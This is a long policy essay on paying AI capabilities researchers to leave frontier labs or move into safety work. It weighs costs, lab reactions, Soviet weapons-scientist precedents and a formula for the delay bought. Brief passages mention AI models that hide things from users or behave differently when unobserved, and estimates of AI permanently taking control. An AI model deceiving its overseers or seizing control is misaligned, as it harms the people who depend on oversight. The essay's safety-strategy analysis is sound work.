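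Even a small increase in the chance of a new lab could outweigh the programme's benefit. If the existing labs replace half the work the hundred researchers would have done, the programme removes about 100 researcher-years. A new lab that brought 200 more researchers into the field and kept them for five years would add 1,000, so the buyout would do net harm if it raised the chance of such a lab by more than ten percentage points. Most new labs would add fewer researcher-years because they hire largely from existing labs, but they can also spread know-how and push rivals to move faster.

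The payments themselves probably wouldn't be decisive. Four million dollars barely pays for a small training run, and investors gave Thinking Machines hundreds of times as much. A funder worried about founders should think more about when contracts end and whether recipients meet. It could spread the end dates over a year or more and avoid organising reunions. It could also pay a smaller amount each year for another five years to anyone who still hadn't returned to capabilities research. Similarly, Washington State paid more for salmon licences from owners who promised not to use their boats in the state's commercial salmon fishery for at least ten years.

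The later payments wouldn't stop researchers from founding a new lab if investors offered them a billion dollars. But they might keep engineers from joining as early employees, and a new lab needs engineers as well as a founder. Helping those engineers find other work they enjoy could be as effective, because people who have done nothing for two years are likely to be bored and may want to return to AI.

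### Partners or adversaries

The labs would have ordinary business reasons to object. They have promised customers working products, and their employment contracts don't usually let staff leave for three months because an outsider has offered to pay them. In 2022, readers of *Convincing All Capability Researchers* argued about how much a funder should care about such objections.

One reader wanted to avoid a conflict with companies by making the offer to them instead of to individuals, in a form they would find exciting. Another welcomed the conflict. This reader thought that if managers threatened people who wanted to spend three months on alignment, researchers would start asking why management was so frightened of it, and imagined the reaction if Google tried to stop its researchers from looking into racial bias.

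The second reader then argued more generally that the leaders of AI companies were already adversaries, because they were paid millions to light "enormous fires next to open fuel repositories". The first replied that the leaders didn't see themselves that way, that people worried about AI hadn't tried nearly hard enough to work with them, and that a declaration of hostility would be very difficult to take back. The second answered that any plan with a chance of working would reduce spending on capabilities, so anyone unwilling to annoy DeepMind's executives had no plan. The first accepted some of this and was willing to annoy people when necessary.

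Paying researchers to leave AI labs could damage the labs' relationship with safety researchers. The two groups have been close, and two of the largest safety teams belonged to DeepMind and OpenAI. That closeness gives safety researchers access to the best models, which they could lose if a funder starts taking the labs' staff. *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes fun of how friendly the two groups had become by imagining a world in which oil companies and environmental groups think of themselves as one community and go to the same parties.

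A buyout would be much cheaper if the employer cooperated. Leaving would cost the typical Anthropic engineer $12.5 million, of which $9 million is unvested shares. If her employer treated the two years as leave and held those shares until she returned, the cost would fall to about $3.5 million. Since she would pay $3 million to stop doing the work, the funder might get her for $500,000 instead of $9.5 million. Being able to return to her old job would also give her less reason to start a rival lab.

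A company would most readily agree to two years' leave for researchers it could spare, and paying for their leave would probably waste the funder's money. How strongly a lab objects is a rough guide to how much it expects to lose, so a programme that no lab objected to would be unlikely to slow AI progress.

The case for trying cooperation is stronger than it was in 2022. Nolan reported that senior executives signed the July 2026 petition, and it would be awkward for them to punish an engineer for slowing down on her own. But they were asking for the government's help, which suggests they wanted something that would apply to their rivals too. A funder could address that concern by paying similar numbers of researchers to leave each leading lab, and telling every lab so.

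If cooperation fails, the labs could match the funder's offers and also stop sharing unreleased models with outside safety researchers who receive money from the same funder. They could also treat doubts about AI as a sign that someone is about to leave, and keep worried staff away from sensitive projects. That would hurt people who never wanted a buyout, because they would lose their influence while continuing their research. A funder that also supports safety research should therefore probably leave the buyout to somebody else, and whoever runs it should not recruit from the petition's signatories.

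### Bribes and prizes

Buyout offers may also offend researchers. During the discussion of Gao's pledge, somebody suggested that lab employees could make up for their capabilities work by donating part of their pay to safety. Others strongly disliked the idea. One said that people often use economic reasoning to get around moral obligations, and asked what would happen if the law let people pay to offset a murder. A buyout pays researchers instead of asking them to donate, but it could draw the same objection. If Ilse thinks her work might kill everyone, she may feel that she should quit without being paid to. If she doesn't think so, she may see the offer as an attempt to buy her opinion.

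Offering money for something people would do out of duty can put them off. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste store nearby, and about half said yes. When they asked again, adding that the government would compensate every resident, only a quarter said yes. But the compensation was a few thousand dollars a year, and nobody had to give up a job. Most people who would lose millions by leaving a lab can't do it from duty alone, so a buyout would deter fewer people who would have left without one.

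It would help if the funder described the payment as compensation, based it on what each person gives up, and published the formula. The funder should not ask recipients to agree with its views. Recipients could also be allowed to direct the money to a charity with no connection to AI. A few might do so, if only to make questions about the payment easier to answer in interviews.

Publicity is another risk. *Convincing All Capability Researchers* itself warned that the plan might convince more people that AGI was worth racing for. Paying an engineer $4 million to stay at home would suggest that her work is powerful. In 2022 that might have been news to some governments and investors. By late 2026 anyone could learn this from Anthropic's share price, so a buyout would tell them little more.

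Rival labs and several governments would like to see a funder's list of the hundred researchers who matter most. Being on the list could also become an honour, which would give students a reason to get very good at capabilities research. The funder would do better to make its offers privately and publish only how many people accepted and what they were paid. Even then, a researcher who turned down $4 million would have good reason to tell her manager about the offer when negotiating a raise.

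## Paying researchers to move into safety work

A funder who pays a capabilities researcher to switch to safety work, rather than to stop working, gets more safety research as well as less capabilities research. The doubts about whether a buyout would slow AI progress apply here too. The amount of safety research gained depends on how good the researcher is at it and whether a safety team has room for them.

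The typical Anthropic engineer in the earlier example would probably also accept a bit less to switch to safety work than to leave for two years. She would lose $12.5 million by leaving, including $1.5 million for damage to her career and giving up work she likes, and switching would spare her some of that $1.5 million. She would still lose the $9 million in unvested shares unless she could switch without leaving the lab.

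### Recruiting everybody

A plan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022 aimed to recruit every capabilities researcher into safety until somebody solved the alignment problem. Volunteers would talk to researchers one at a time, learn which arguments worked, and train newcomers who would then train others. The plan included fellowships and retreats, but its author expected that trying to outbid rich companies might eventually stop working, so the plan also relied heavily on prestige. The author hoped AI labs might end up like oil companies, which pay well but aren't admired for it.

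In reply, a critic advised against going ahead. More than 10,000 people had attended a single machine learning conference in 2019, and the whole field, including engineers, had hundreds of thousands of people to talk to. Several prominent researchers had already spent dozens of hours on arguments about AI risk and remained unconvinced. Others might find an organised campaign to convert them weird or even unethical, and the campaign might convince reckless people that AGI was worth racing for.

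The plan's supporters accepted some of this. One answered that the campaign could start with less important researchers and approach the leading ones once it had better arguments. But the critic had another objection, which matters more to a funder. Even if the recruiting worked, nearly all the benefit of moving people from capabilities to safety would come from the extra safety research, and very little from slowing capabilities.

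### One person in thirty thousand

The objection depends on logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of a field's effort produces the same amount of progress. Going from 300 researchers to 600 then helps a field as much as going from 30,000 to 60,000. In a field of N researchers, one more adds an amount of progress proportional to 1/N.

Suppose S people work on safety and C on capabilities, and a doubling matters equally in both. Moving one person gives

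benefit from more safety work / benefit from less capabilities work = (1/S) / (1/C) = C/S

The critic said only that capabilities research was several orders of magnitude larger. Later that year, Akash (2022) argued in *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* that about half of alignment researchers should work on delaying AI. A commenter who doubted this said there were perhaps 300 alignment researchers and 30,000 people trying to advance capabilities. With those figures, one person moving from capabilities to safety adds 0.33% to safety research and removes 0.0033% from capabilities research, so the proportional effect on safety is 100 times as large.

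One of the recruitment plan's supporters thought that fewer than 1,000 people were really advancing general capabilities, since a few companies and top universities made about 80% of the progress. That estimate cuts the ratio of capabilities researchers to safety researchers to about 3 to 1, but it compares only the core capabilities researchers with everyone in safety. Another of Akash's readers guessed that about 30 people were pushing the frontier of alignment and maybe 3,000 that of capabilities, which brings the ratio back to 100 to 1.

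Both fields have grown since then. A September 2025 count of safety organisations found about 620 people doing technical safety research and 490 working on policy, advocacy and similar work. The technical group had been growing by about 21% a year, and at that rate it would reach roughly 750 by autumn 2026. The earlier guesses for capabilities were 1,000 people with rare skills, or 10,000 whose daily work improves the models.

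| Capabilities researchers | Safety researchers | Added to safety by one switch | Removed from capabilities | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 300 | 0.33% | 0.0033% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 300 | 0.33% | 0.1% | 3.3 |
| 3,000 | 30 | 3.3% | 0.033% | 100 |
| 10,000 | 750 | 0.13% | 0.01% | 13 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 0.13% | 0.1% | 1.3 |

The figure of 750 is probably too low. The count included only 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, and it missed many academics and Chinese groups. It listed 10 people at a Berkeley centre, but a member said the centre had about 18. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at the companies alone. If the field is twice as large as the count, the last two ratios fall by half.

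Based on headcounts alone, the case for ignoring the delay is much weaker than it was in 2022. For someone in the core group, the two effects look about equal.

### Putting delay and safety in the same units

These ratios are based on the assumption that a 1% cut in capabilities research is worth as much as a 1% increase in safety research. One of Akash's readers supported a similar assumption by arguing that if AI arrives 1% later, everybody in safety gets 1% more time, which is worth about as much as 1% more safety researchers. In a field of 300, an average researcher who gives up a year of safety work to delay AI breaks even if the delay is 0.33% of a year, or a little over a day.

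The same reader pointed out that time becomes more valuable as the safety field grows, because more people can use it, while an extra researcher probably becomes less valuable. With 750 people in the field, the break-even delay falls to about half a day.

That comparison is about the length of the delay, though, and losing 1% of capabilities researchers doesn't delay AI by 1%. On the earlier estimates, it slows progress by about 0.1%, and by half that after the labs have replaced some of the lost work. Safety research has diminishing returns too, but it probably depends less on huge numbers of chips. If 1% more safety researchers means 0.5% more safety progress (a guess), the sum for one average researcher who switches is

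- more safety work: 0.13% × 0.5 = 0.067%
- less capabilities work: 0.01% × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0005%

The ratio is about 130, or about 13 for one of the 1,000 people with rare skills. The same adjustments would turn the 2022 ratio of 100 into about 1,000, so delay now matters relatively more than it did then. This is partly because the new estimate uses a narrower count of capabilities researchers, 10,000 instead of 30,000. For nearly everyone, the extra safety research still matters far more than the slowdown.

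Top researchers are the exception, though they would also cost far more to move. If the best 100 researchers do half of all capabilities work, each does about fifty times as much as the average researcher. The slowdown from moving one of them would then be worth about 40% as much as a safety researcher's work, or 80% if nobody could replace any of what they did.

Logarithmic returns are only an assumption. If each researcher contributed the same amount regardless of how many others there were, the sizes of the two fields would not matter, and the funder would need to compare the good done by a year of safety research with the harm done by a year of capabilities research. The critic of the recruitment plan added that nobody knows how much safety research is needed. Solving alignment might take twice as much effort as all capabilities research, or a millionth as much.

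Preferring the safety effect also makes some political sense. The commenter with the 30,000 figure argued that companies will resist a slowdown in proportion to how many people have a stake in AI, but would happily adopt a cheap safety technique and might even be grateful for it. A lab that has just lost Ilse won't be grateful to the funder, but it may still use her results.

### Whom to recruit

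If a researcher's leaving capabilities work is worth less than 1% of what she could do in safety, a funder should recruit whoever would be best at safety research, whatever they did before. A physicist who would be 1% better at it than the capabilities researcher is the better choice, even though hiring him doesn't slow AI.

He is also likely to be much cheaper. The average lab researcher costs $2 million a year, as much as five people on $400,000. Even if each of the five did only half as much safety research as Ilse, together they would do two and a half times as much.

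I would still consider what people did before, because they learn from that work. Somebody who has trained frontier models knows how they go wrong, which experiments are feasible, and which safety techniques a product team would refuse to use. Very few physicists know any of this. If Ilse would do five times as much useful safety research as the average newcomer, she might be worth her price, but because of what she knows rather than because the lab loses her.

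A capabilities researcher's move into safety work is worth funding as safety research if the funder would pay the same amount for her had she already left the lab last year. If it would not, the funder is relying on her departure to slow AI progress, and for anyone but a top researcher that delay is too small to justify the price.

### A queue at the door

The 2022 critic doubted that safety research could absorb many people, because the field had too few mentors and no agreement on which problems to work on. Mentors were still scarce in late 2025, when MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for people entering the field, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described plenty of talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. Even organisations with money to hire were extremely selective, because they could only take people who needed little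 supervision and could contribute straight away.

Employers relied heavily on recommendations from people they trusted, because a bad hire would use up scarce supervision. They gave little weight to professors' references, since professors routinely call their students brilliant. A capabilities researcher whom nobody in safety has worked with may therefore have trouble getting hired, however good she is.

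*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes what applicants face, based on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, while positions elsewhere stayed open for months. One senior applicant went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Most of the applicants interviewed were not AI researchers, and some hiring managers found that candidates with impressive CVs did badly when tested. Even so, hiring like this is likely to put people off, although those in the field say they urgently need more staff.

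Suppose that in her first year Ilse does half as much as an average safety researcher and needs help that takes up a tenth of a senior researcher's time. If that senior researcher does the work of three average ones, the field gains only 0.2 researcher-years. In her second year she does a full year's work and needs a third as much help, so the field gains 0.9 researcher-years, for a total of 1.1 over the two years the funder pays for.

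Suppose instead that she can work independently from the start and supervises two juniors who would otherwise still be looking for a job. If each junior does half as much as an average researcher, the field gains two researcher-years a year, or four in total. That is nearly three researcher-years more than in the previous case. The delay from her leaving capabilities work would be worth about 0.015 researcher-years.

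The best argument for recruiting senior people from the labs may be that they could relieve the shortage of supervisors. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck and says that good managers often don't need to be great researchers, but do need some familiarity with safety research, management experience, and strong interpersonal skills. A pretraining lead who has kept thirty people working towards the same training run may already have the management experience and interpersonal skills. However, people who care about safety generally want to do the research themselves, and someone who has just given up millions to work on safety may want this even more.

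Someone can manage people well without knowing what to study. MATS's interviewees valued "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions, scope projects sensibly and set priorities without constant guidance, and MATS called it perhaps the hardest skill to develop. Ilse has it for capabilities research, where she can learn from a benchmark within days whether an idea worked. In safety research, she may have to decide whether a model that behaves well in tests would also behave well when nobody was checking, and her intuitions may not help. Colbourn's plan for a two-week retreat before any long offer therefore makes sense, although the funder would learn much more from three or six months of paid work.

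AI is making experience more valuable. According to MATS, experienced engineers spot and correct badly designed code written by AI systems, while juniors often accept it and somebody has to rewrite it later. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer people for junior technical work and more people with judgement. That favours recruits from the labs over new graduates.

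### When safety research speeds things up

Ilse might still advance capabilities after moving to a safety team. Safety work has advanced them before, and learning from human feedback is the obvious example. One of Akash's readers said that a lot of capabilities advances had come from work meant for alignment. Another had ideas for interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and feared that they could speed AI up but not slow it down.

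In the units used above, a year of Ilse's safety work is worth about as much as slowing AI progress by 0.067% for a year. If one of her results speeds up progress by that much for a year, it cancels her whole contribution. An average capabilities researcher speeds up progress by about a hundredth of this, so most safety projects could help the labs a little and still be well worth doing. The danger comes from a rare result that speeds up progress a lot, and people with a long record of improving models are probably the most likely to produce one.

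A funder could ask researchers who move into safety work to show risky results to a small panel before publishing them. This would delay some useful safety work, and the panel would have to guess how risky each result was. The funder could also steer the researchers towards work that helps competing labs less, such as testing whether models hide things from their users, although a lab could use even a good test to find what to fix in its next product.

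### What is on offer now

Existing programmes mostly recruit people from outside the labs. OpenAI's Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives outside researchers a stipend, access to models and technical support, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research*. Fellows are expected to produce work such as a paper, benchmark or dataset, and generally have no authority over what OpenAI releases. Google has student and fellowship programmes that include some safety work, and Microsoft and Meta fund outside research through grants and residencies.

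Anthropic's version has offered $3,850 a week for four months, plus around $15,000 a month of computing power, or about $127,000 per fellow. The $4 million needed to pay one average lab researcher not to work for two years could instead fund about thirty of these fellowships, or ten researcher-years. The stipend is equivalent to $200,000 a year, which is a good income almost anywhere but a tenth of what the average lab researcher gives up by leaving. It will appeal much more to a postdoc than to someone with $9 million in unvested shares.

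Many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and an estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete a technical safety fellowship in 2026. That is about three times the estimated 750 people in the whole technical field. MATS says that 80% of those who finished its programme before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, but it is one of the most prestigious programmes, and the field would have to grow much faster than it has to employ the same share of 2,000 fellows. Adding junior fellowships would therefore do little to help. A programme for experienced lab researchers, with a job at the end, would meet a greater need.

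Such a programme would also need people to choose the recruits and check their work. By one recent estimate, only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. They say they already miss good opportunities because they lack time, so a funder offering millions per person should probably hire its own grantmakers.

### Switching without leaving

In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to safety work. An engineer who moves within a company keeps her salary, her colleagues and her unvested shares, so the minimum payment she would accept to move, which is what makes a buyout so expensive, falls almost to zero. She also doesn't have to persuade a small non-profit to hire her. MATS found that when labs need people to put safety techniques into products, they mostly use their own engineers, who already understand the company's systems. It also found that outsiders can't really learn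 this work elsewhere.

At Anthropic's average staff cost of $1.3 million a year, 150 people cost about $195 million annually, roughly what donors gave to all of AI safety in 2023 or 2024. If all 150 did the kind of work counted in the 750 estimate, they would add 20% to it. A company did this with a single decision, and no outside funder has done anything comparable.

The effect on capabilities was probably small. If all 150 came from the 10,000 people whose daily work makes models better, and nobody took over their old work, that group would have shrunk by 1.5%. In the year to September, Anthropic's total headcount grew by 150 people every two weeks or slightly longer, on average.

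A company can also reverse a transfer as easily as it makes one, or withhold the resources it promised, as OpenAI did with Leike and Sutskever's team. A lab has some freedom over what it calls safety, too. Making a model follow instructions more reliably might reduce the risk of an accident, but it also makes the model easier to sell. An outside funder could ask labs to report how many people had moved, for how long, and what they did. It could also offer to pay part of the cost of further transfers, but a lab as rich as Anthropic doesn't need the money and would be tempted to collect it for transfers it had already planned.

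### The weapons scientists

The closest precedent for paying large numbers of researchers to change fields is the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Western governments worried that scientists who had built its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would sell their knowledge abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the ISTC, which arranged and financed civilian projects for these scientists, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. It started work in 1994. A sister centre opened in Ukraine.

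The scientists proposed civilian research and the ISTC paid for it. Their projects included tracking space debris and looking for vaccines against diseases such as Ebola. The National Research Council's *The Unique U.S.-Russian Relationship in Biological Science and Biotechnology* (2013) gives a total of about 74,000 participants and more than $860 million over nearly two decades, or about $11,600 per participant. The cost of one average two-year buyout of an AI researcher would have paid for about 340 participants.

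Most of the scientists stayed at their old institutes. The National Academies noted that these institutes still did weapons work, so scientists with ISTC grants might still be spending some of their time on it. This was much more like a transfer within a lab than a buyout. Keeping scientists in place made the programme cheap and easy to join, but the sponsors could not be sure how much weapons research they had stopped.

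A critic quoted by Lincoln Daily News (2011) thought that supporting the institutes had probably undone whatever good the programme did. Someone else replied that Russia's institutes threatened the United States much less than the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea. The critic wanted less weapons research in Russia, while the other mainly wanted to keep the scientists from going to Iran. An AI funder would have to choose between similar aims, since paying a careful lab to move its engineers to safety helps that lab even if it keeps them away from a reckless one.

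The US Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention also gave former weapons scientists civilian work, but GAO (2007) concluded that it had paid many people who didn't claim to have worked on weapons of mass destruction. Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008) reports that about 15% of the scientists whose cases the auditors checked were born in 1970 or later, so they were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons.

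An error like this would ruin a buyout. It would matter less to a funder that cares mainly about safety research, because someone who exaggerated her past capabilities work could still be a good safety researcher, even if the funder overpaid for her.

### Did the grants change their minds?

Deborah Yarsike Ball and Theodore Gerber surveyed about 600 Russian physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 institutes in 2002 and 2003. About a fifth said they would consider working in a country such as Iran or North Korea (Ball and Gerber 2005, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*). Half of those surveyed had received Western grants, 12% had applied and been turned down, and 38% had never applied.

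The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, a summary of a talk by Ball, reports that 12% of scientists with Western grants were willing to move to one of these countries, compared with 25% of those without. Scientists with only Russian grants were also more willing to go than those with Western grants. 61% of respondents agreed that Western grants and contracts had encouraged Russian scientists to do more non-military work.

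Ball concluded that "the programs work". They may well have, but the survey can't show how much. The grants weren't assigned at random, and scientists who wanted to work with Americans were presumably more likely to apply for them and less interested in working in North Korea. It was also easy for scientists to say what they would or wouldn't consider, and the ISTC had paid for the survey. Russia's atomic energy ministry refused to let the researchers into its institutes, so the survey missed many of the nuclear scientists people worried about most.

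Even if the grants caused the whole difference of 13 percentage points, only about one grant in eight changed a scientist's answer. At $11,600 per grant, each changed answer cost around $90,000, which is a low price if it kept a bomb designer out of Iran. At the same success rate, paying AI researchers $4 million each would cost about $31 million for each researcher whose mind it changed.

### Five hundred dollars

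Better evidence comes from a grant program funded by the financier George Soros, who announced in December 1992 that he would spend $100 million on science in the former Soviet Union. His foundation gave $500 each, about a year's salary at the time, to scientists who had published at least three papers in certain journals since 1988. It paid almost everyone who qualified and applied, and got the money out within four months.

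*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) used the three-paper rule to estimate the effect of grants given to more than 28,000 scientists. Scientists who just qualified were very similar to those who just missed, so a sharp difference in their later careers was probably due to the grants. For scientists near the cutoff, the grants more than doubled publications and led many to stay in research.

The 2011 version of *Saving Soviet Science* reports that half of the scientists who narrowly missed getting a grant were still publishing between 1998 and 2002. A grant raised that share by 40 percentage points. It also added 4.8 papers per scientist between 1994 and 2002, on top of an average of 3.5, at a cost of about $100 per paper.

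These estimates are less certain than they look. Many people who qualified never applied, so qualifying raised the chance of getting a grant by only 15 percentage points. Ganguli had to attribute the whole jump in results to the extra 15% who got grants, which magnifies any error. In a simpler comparison that counted everyone who qualified, whether or not they got the money, those who qualified published about 20% more a year. Ganguli treats this as a lower bound.

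The results for Moscow are the most useful for a funder of AI researchers. The grants had a large effect on whether scientists stayed in research outside the capital, but no effect in Moscow, where living costs were higher, private employers offered more alternatives, and scientists had a better chance of finding other grants. The grants did reduce emigration among Muscovites who kept publishing, but they weren't enough to keep scientists from taking other jobs in the city. AI researchers in San Francisco have far better alternatives than scientists had in Moscow in 1993.

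Soros was also paying people to continue the work they loved, which is much easier than paying them to change. The ISTC did ask scientists to change their work, but they had little to give up, because Russian state funding for science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told The Moscow Times (2011) that the centre had been "a lifeline" for people who might otherwise have become desperate enough to sell their services elsewhere. An AI researcher with a rising salary and three job offers has much less need for such funding.

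As Russia recovered, it needed the ISTC less. International contributions to projects began to fall in 2003, some Russian officials questioned the centre's purpose, and Russia eventually withdrew. Schweitzer (2012), who had predicted at the start that the centre would last ten years, wrote that it was always going to be a temporary fix. In January 2026, the United States ordered its withdrawal from the sister centre in Ukraine, according to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center that kept Soviet weapons scientists* (2026).

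The Soviet programmes would be a much better guide if the AI boom ended. A lab that ran out of money might lay off hundreds of people whose shares were now worthless, and a safety organisation could then hire an experienced pretraining engineer for a normal salary. Hiring them would do little to slow AI progress further, because the crash would already have slowed the field. But the funder would get good safety researchers cheaply, and might keep some of them from joining whichever lab was still hiring and cared least about safety. A funder with $400 million might do better to save some of it for a crash than to spend it all while the labs are paying $2 million a year.

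## How much delay a given sum could buy, and what the delay is worth

A funder who spends the money now can combine the steps of a buyout in one formula:

delay = T × f × q × a × (1 − r) × e

T is the length of the programme, f is the share of the field's researchers who take the offer, and q is how much work they do compared with an average researcher. The other variables are additionality (a), the replacement rate (r) and the labour elasticity of progress (e). Multiplying f, q and a gives the share of research labour that the payments remove, and r and e are used to convert that share into a slowdown in progress. If progress is 1% slower for 100 days, the field ends up one day behind.

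This works only for small cuts, because it assumes that losing 50% of researchers reduces research input fifty times as much as losing 1%. Under that assumption, with labour's share of research at 0.3, losing half the researchers would reduce the field's research input by 15%. The earlier estimates for a loss that size ranged from 17% to 43%, depending on how well chips can replace people.

### A billion dollars

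Suppose a funder spends $1 billion paying 100 of 5,000 researchers $10 million each to stop capabilities research for a year, and none of them would have left anyway. The first three rows of the table show how much the result depends on the other inputs. The last row uses figures from the earlier sections.

| Case | Quality (q) | Additionality (a) | Replacement (r) | Elasticity (e) | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
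| Pessimistic | 1 | 100% | 95% | 0.1 | 53 minutes |
| Middle | 3 | 100% | 70% | 0.2 | 1.3 days |
| Optimistic | 10 | 100% | 30% | 0.5 | 26 days |
| Evidence-based | 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 0.1 | 6.6 hours |

At average pay, two years cost $4 million per person, so in the last row the same $1 billion pays 250 of the field's 10,000 researchers, close to the earlier guess of how many would accept. Half of them would have left anyway, and the rest do 60% as much as an average researcher, so the payments remove 0.75% of the field's research labour. Replacements make up half of that loss, and the remaining 0.375% slows progress by 0.0375%. Over two years the field falls 6.6 hours behind, at about $150 million an hour.

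The optimistic delay is 700 times the pessimistic one. The replacement rate accounts for a factor of 14, quality for 10 and elasticity for 5. The evidence narrows elasticity the most, to about 0.05 to 0.2. The replacement rate is harder to estimate, and errors in it matter most when it is high. Raising it from 90% to 95% halves the delay, while raising it from 30% to 35% shortens the delay by only a fourteenth.

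Quality varies more than any other factor, from 0.6 times an average researcher's output for the most likely volunteers to perhaps 50 times for the best hundred people in the field. Better researchers also cost more. A billion dollars pays for eight top researchers at $125 million each, and each would have to do about 19 times as much as an average researcher to cause the same 6.6-hour delay. If they did 50 times as much, the delay would be about 18 hours. Quality therefore matters most, and a funder can at least influence it by choosing whom to approach.

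Even a 5% chance of the optimistic case would add 1.3 days to the expected delay, nearly five times the evidence-based estimate. That case may also be more plausible than it seems, because researchers who contribute ten times as much as the average researcher are probably the hardest to replace, though a lab would also try hardest to keep them.

### What the formula leaves out

A walkout by hundreds of people at once would buy delay at about a twentieth of the price per hour, if the conditional pledge ever took effect. If 700 researchers left for three months, their labs would have little time to train anyone and might replace only 20% of the lost work. The delay would be about 12 hours, and the $87.5 million strike fund described earlier would cover the walkout.

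The formula also treats a team as the sum of its members. Suppose the twenty people who run pretraining at one lab left for two years, and the lab's next big run started two months late because nobody else there had done one before. Twenty average researchers are 0.2% of the field, and the formula would predict a delay of less than two hours.

Paying researchers to leave could also affect politics. If seeing 250 researchers give up their work made a law that delays AI by a year even 0.1 percentage points more likely, that would add almost nine hours of expected delay, more than the loss of their work would cause. But it could instead make such a law less likely, since opponents would say that a rich donor had bought the protest.

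### Rivals set a ceiling

If the leading lab is delayed by two months and its nearest rival is three weeks behind it, overall AI progress is delayed by three weeks at most, however much the funder spent.

The same ceiling applies to slowing all the leaders together. Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez, who wrote the 2022 post on buying time, guessed that the leading labs were more than six months ahead of less careful competitors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published soon after the July 2026 petition, puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. But it estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. The ceiling is therefore somewhat higher than the lead itself.

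A buyout spread across the big labs would delay them by hours or days, far below this ceiling. The ceiling matters for a long walkout, or for a programme aimed at one company. It also means that the leaders can use up their lead only once. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, calls this "burning a lead", and a careful lab that has lost its lead to a buyout can't use it later to test a dangerous model for longer. Larsen thought the strongest argument against buying time was the risk that a less careful developer would get there first. He and his co-authors still favoured it, because they thought the main danger was that nobody would solve the alignment problem.

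### What a day is worth

A delay gives all safety researchers more time, including the best, who Larsen and his co-authors thought might be 50 to 100 times as valuable as the median researcher.

The delay does little for safety research, though, given the price of a buyout. If 750 technical safety researchers each get another 6.6 hours, the field gains a little over half a researcher-year. Even the optimistic estimate of 26 days would add only about 50 researcher-years, while a billion dollars would pay for 2,500 at $400,000 each. The field couldn't absorb 2,500 new people quickly, and some research has to happen in sequence, but these limits would have to make direct funding vastly less useful before the delay was worth as much.

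So most of a delay's value has to come from elsewhere. Grace points out that a one-year delay gives everyone on Earth another year, in which relations between countries can improve and public opinion can change as fast as it did in February 2020. If AI is likely to kill people, the delay also lets them live longer.

Delay also prolongs other dangers, which Carlsmith weighs against the reduction in AI risk. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1% yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. If safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would remove both dangers, a year of delay is worth having when it cuts the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve this, because safety researchers would still be solving the easier problems.

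In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom places less value on delay because he deliberately counts only people alive now, 170,000 of whom die each day. In his simplest model, they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well and medicine stops ageing. Launching it immediately then raises their life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone. When he adds the option of waiting for safety to improve, the best wait is usually a few years, and sometimes none.

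Some writers object to these conclusions. The blogger haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls it abhorrent to argue for faster AI in the present circumstances, and Carlsmith thinks ignoring future generations is a glaring moral omission. Future people would favour waiting whenever it makes their existence more likely.

The cost per life saved depends heavily on the value of a day of delay. Suppose a year of delay cuts the chance that AI kills everyone by one percentage point. The evidence-based estimate of 6.6 hours of delay would then save 60,000 of the 8 billion people alive, in expectation. If safe superintelligence would otherwise have ended all deaths 6.6 hours sooner, a generous assumption, the delay would also lead to about 47,000 deaths. The net gain would be 13,000 lives, at about $75,000 each. Charities that hand out malaria nets save a life for roughly $5,000.

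In a more frightening example, AI Futures Project uses illustrative figures of a 75% chance that AI permanently takes control if development races ahead at full speed, and about 40% under careful American regulation. It thinks such regulation could delay AI by about a year. If losing control meant that everyone died, and each part of that year counted equally, the same 6.6 hours of delay would save two million lives for less than $500 each. But most of the reduction in risk would come from safety rules and from time gained when AI was already very advanced, neither of which a buyout offers.

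### Early days and late days

An extra year just before the most dangerous systems arrive is probably worth much more than an extra year now. Larsen and colleagues expected there to be more safety researchers by then, who would know what kind of system they had to make safe. These researchers would also have AI assistants, which might make a year of research five to ten times as valuable. Larsen and colleagues thought that slowing progress by persuading some capabilities researchers to switch would not bring the benefits of knowing the system or having the assistants, and the same applies to paying capabilities researchers to leave. If the frightening example overstates the value of early time by a factor of ten, the cost per life rises to about $6,000, close to the figure for malaria nets.

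Bostrom also prefers a late delay. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching highly capable AI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it fully to use. Grace notes that if the world can slow down only for a limited time, it may be better to save that time for later.

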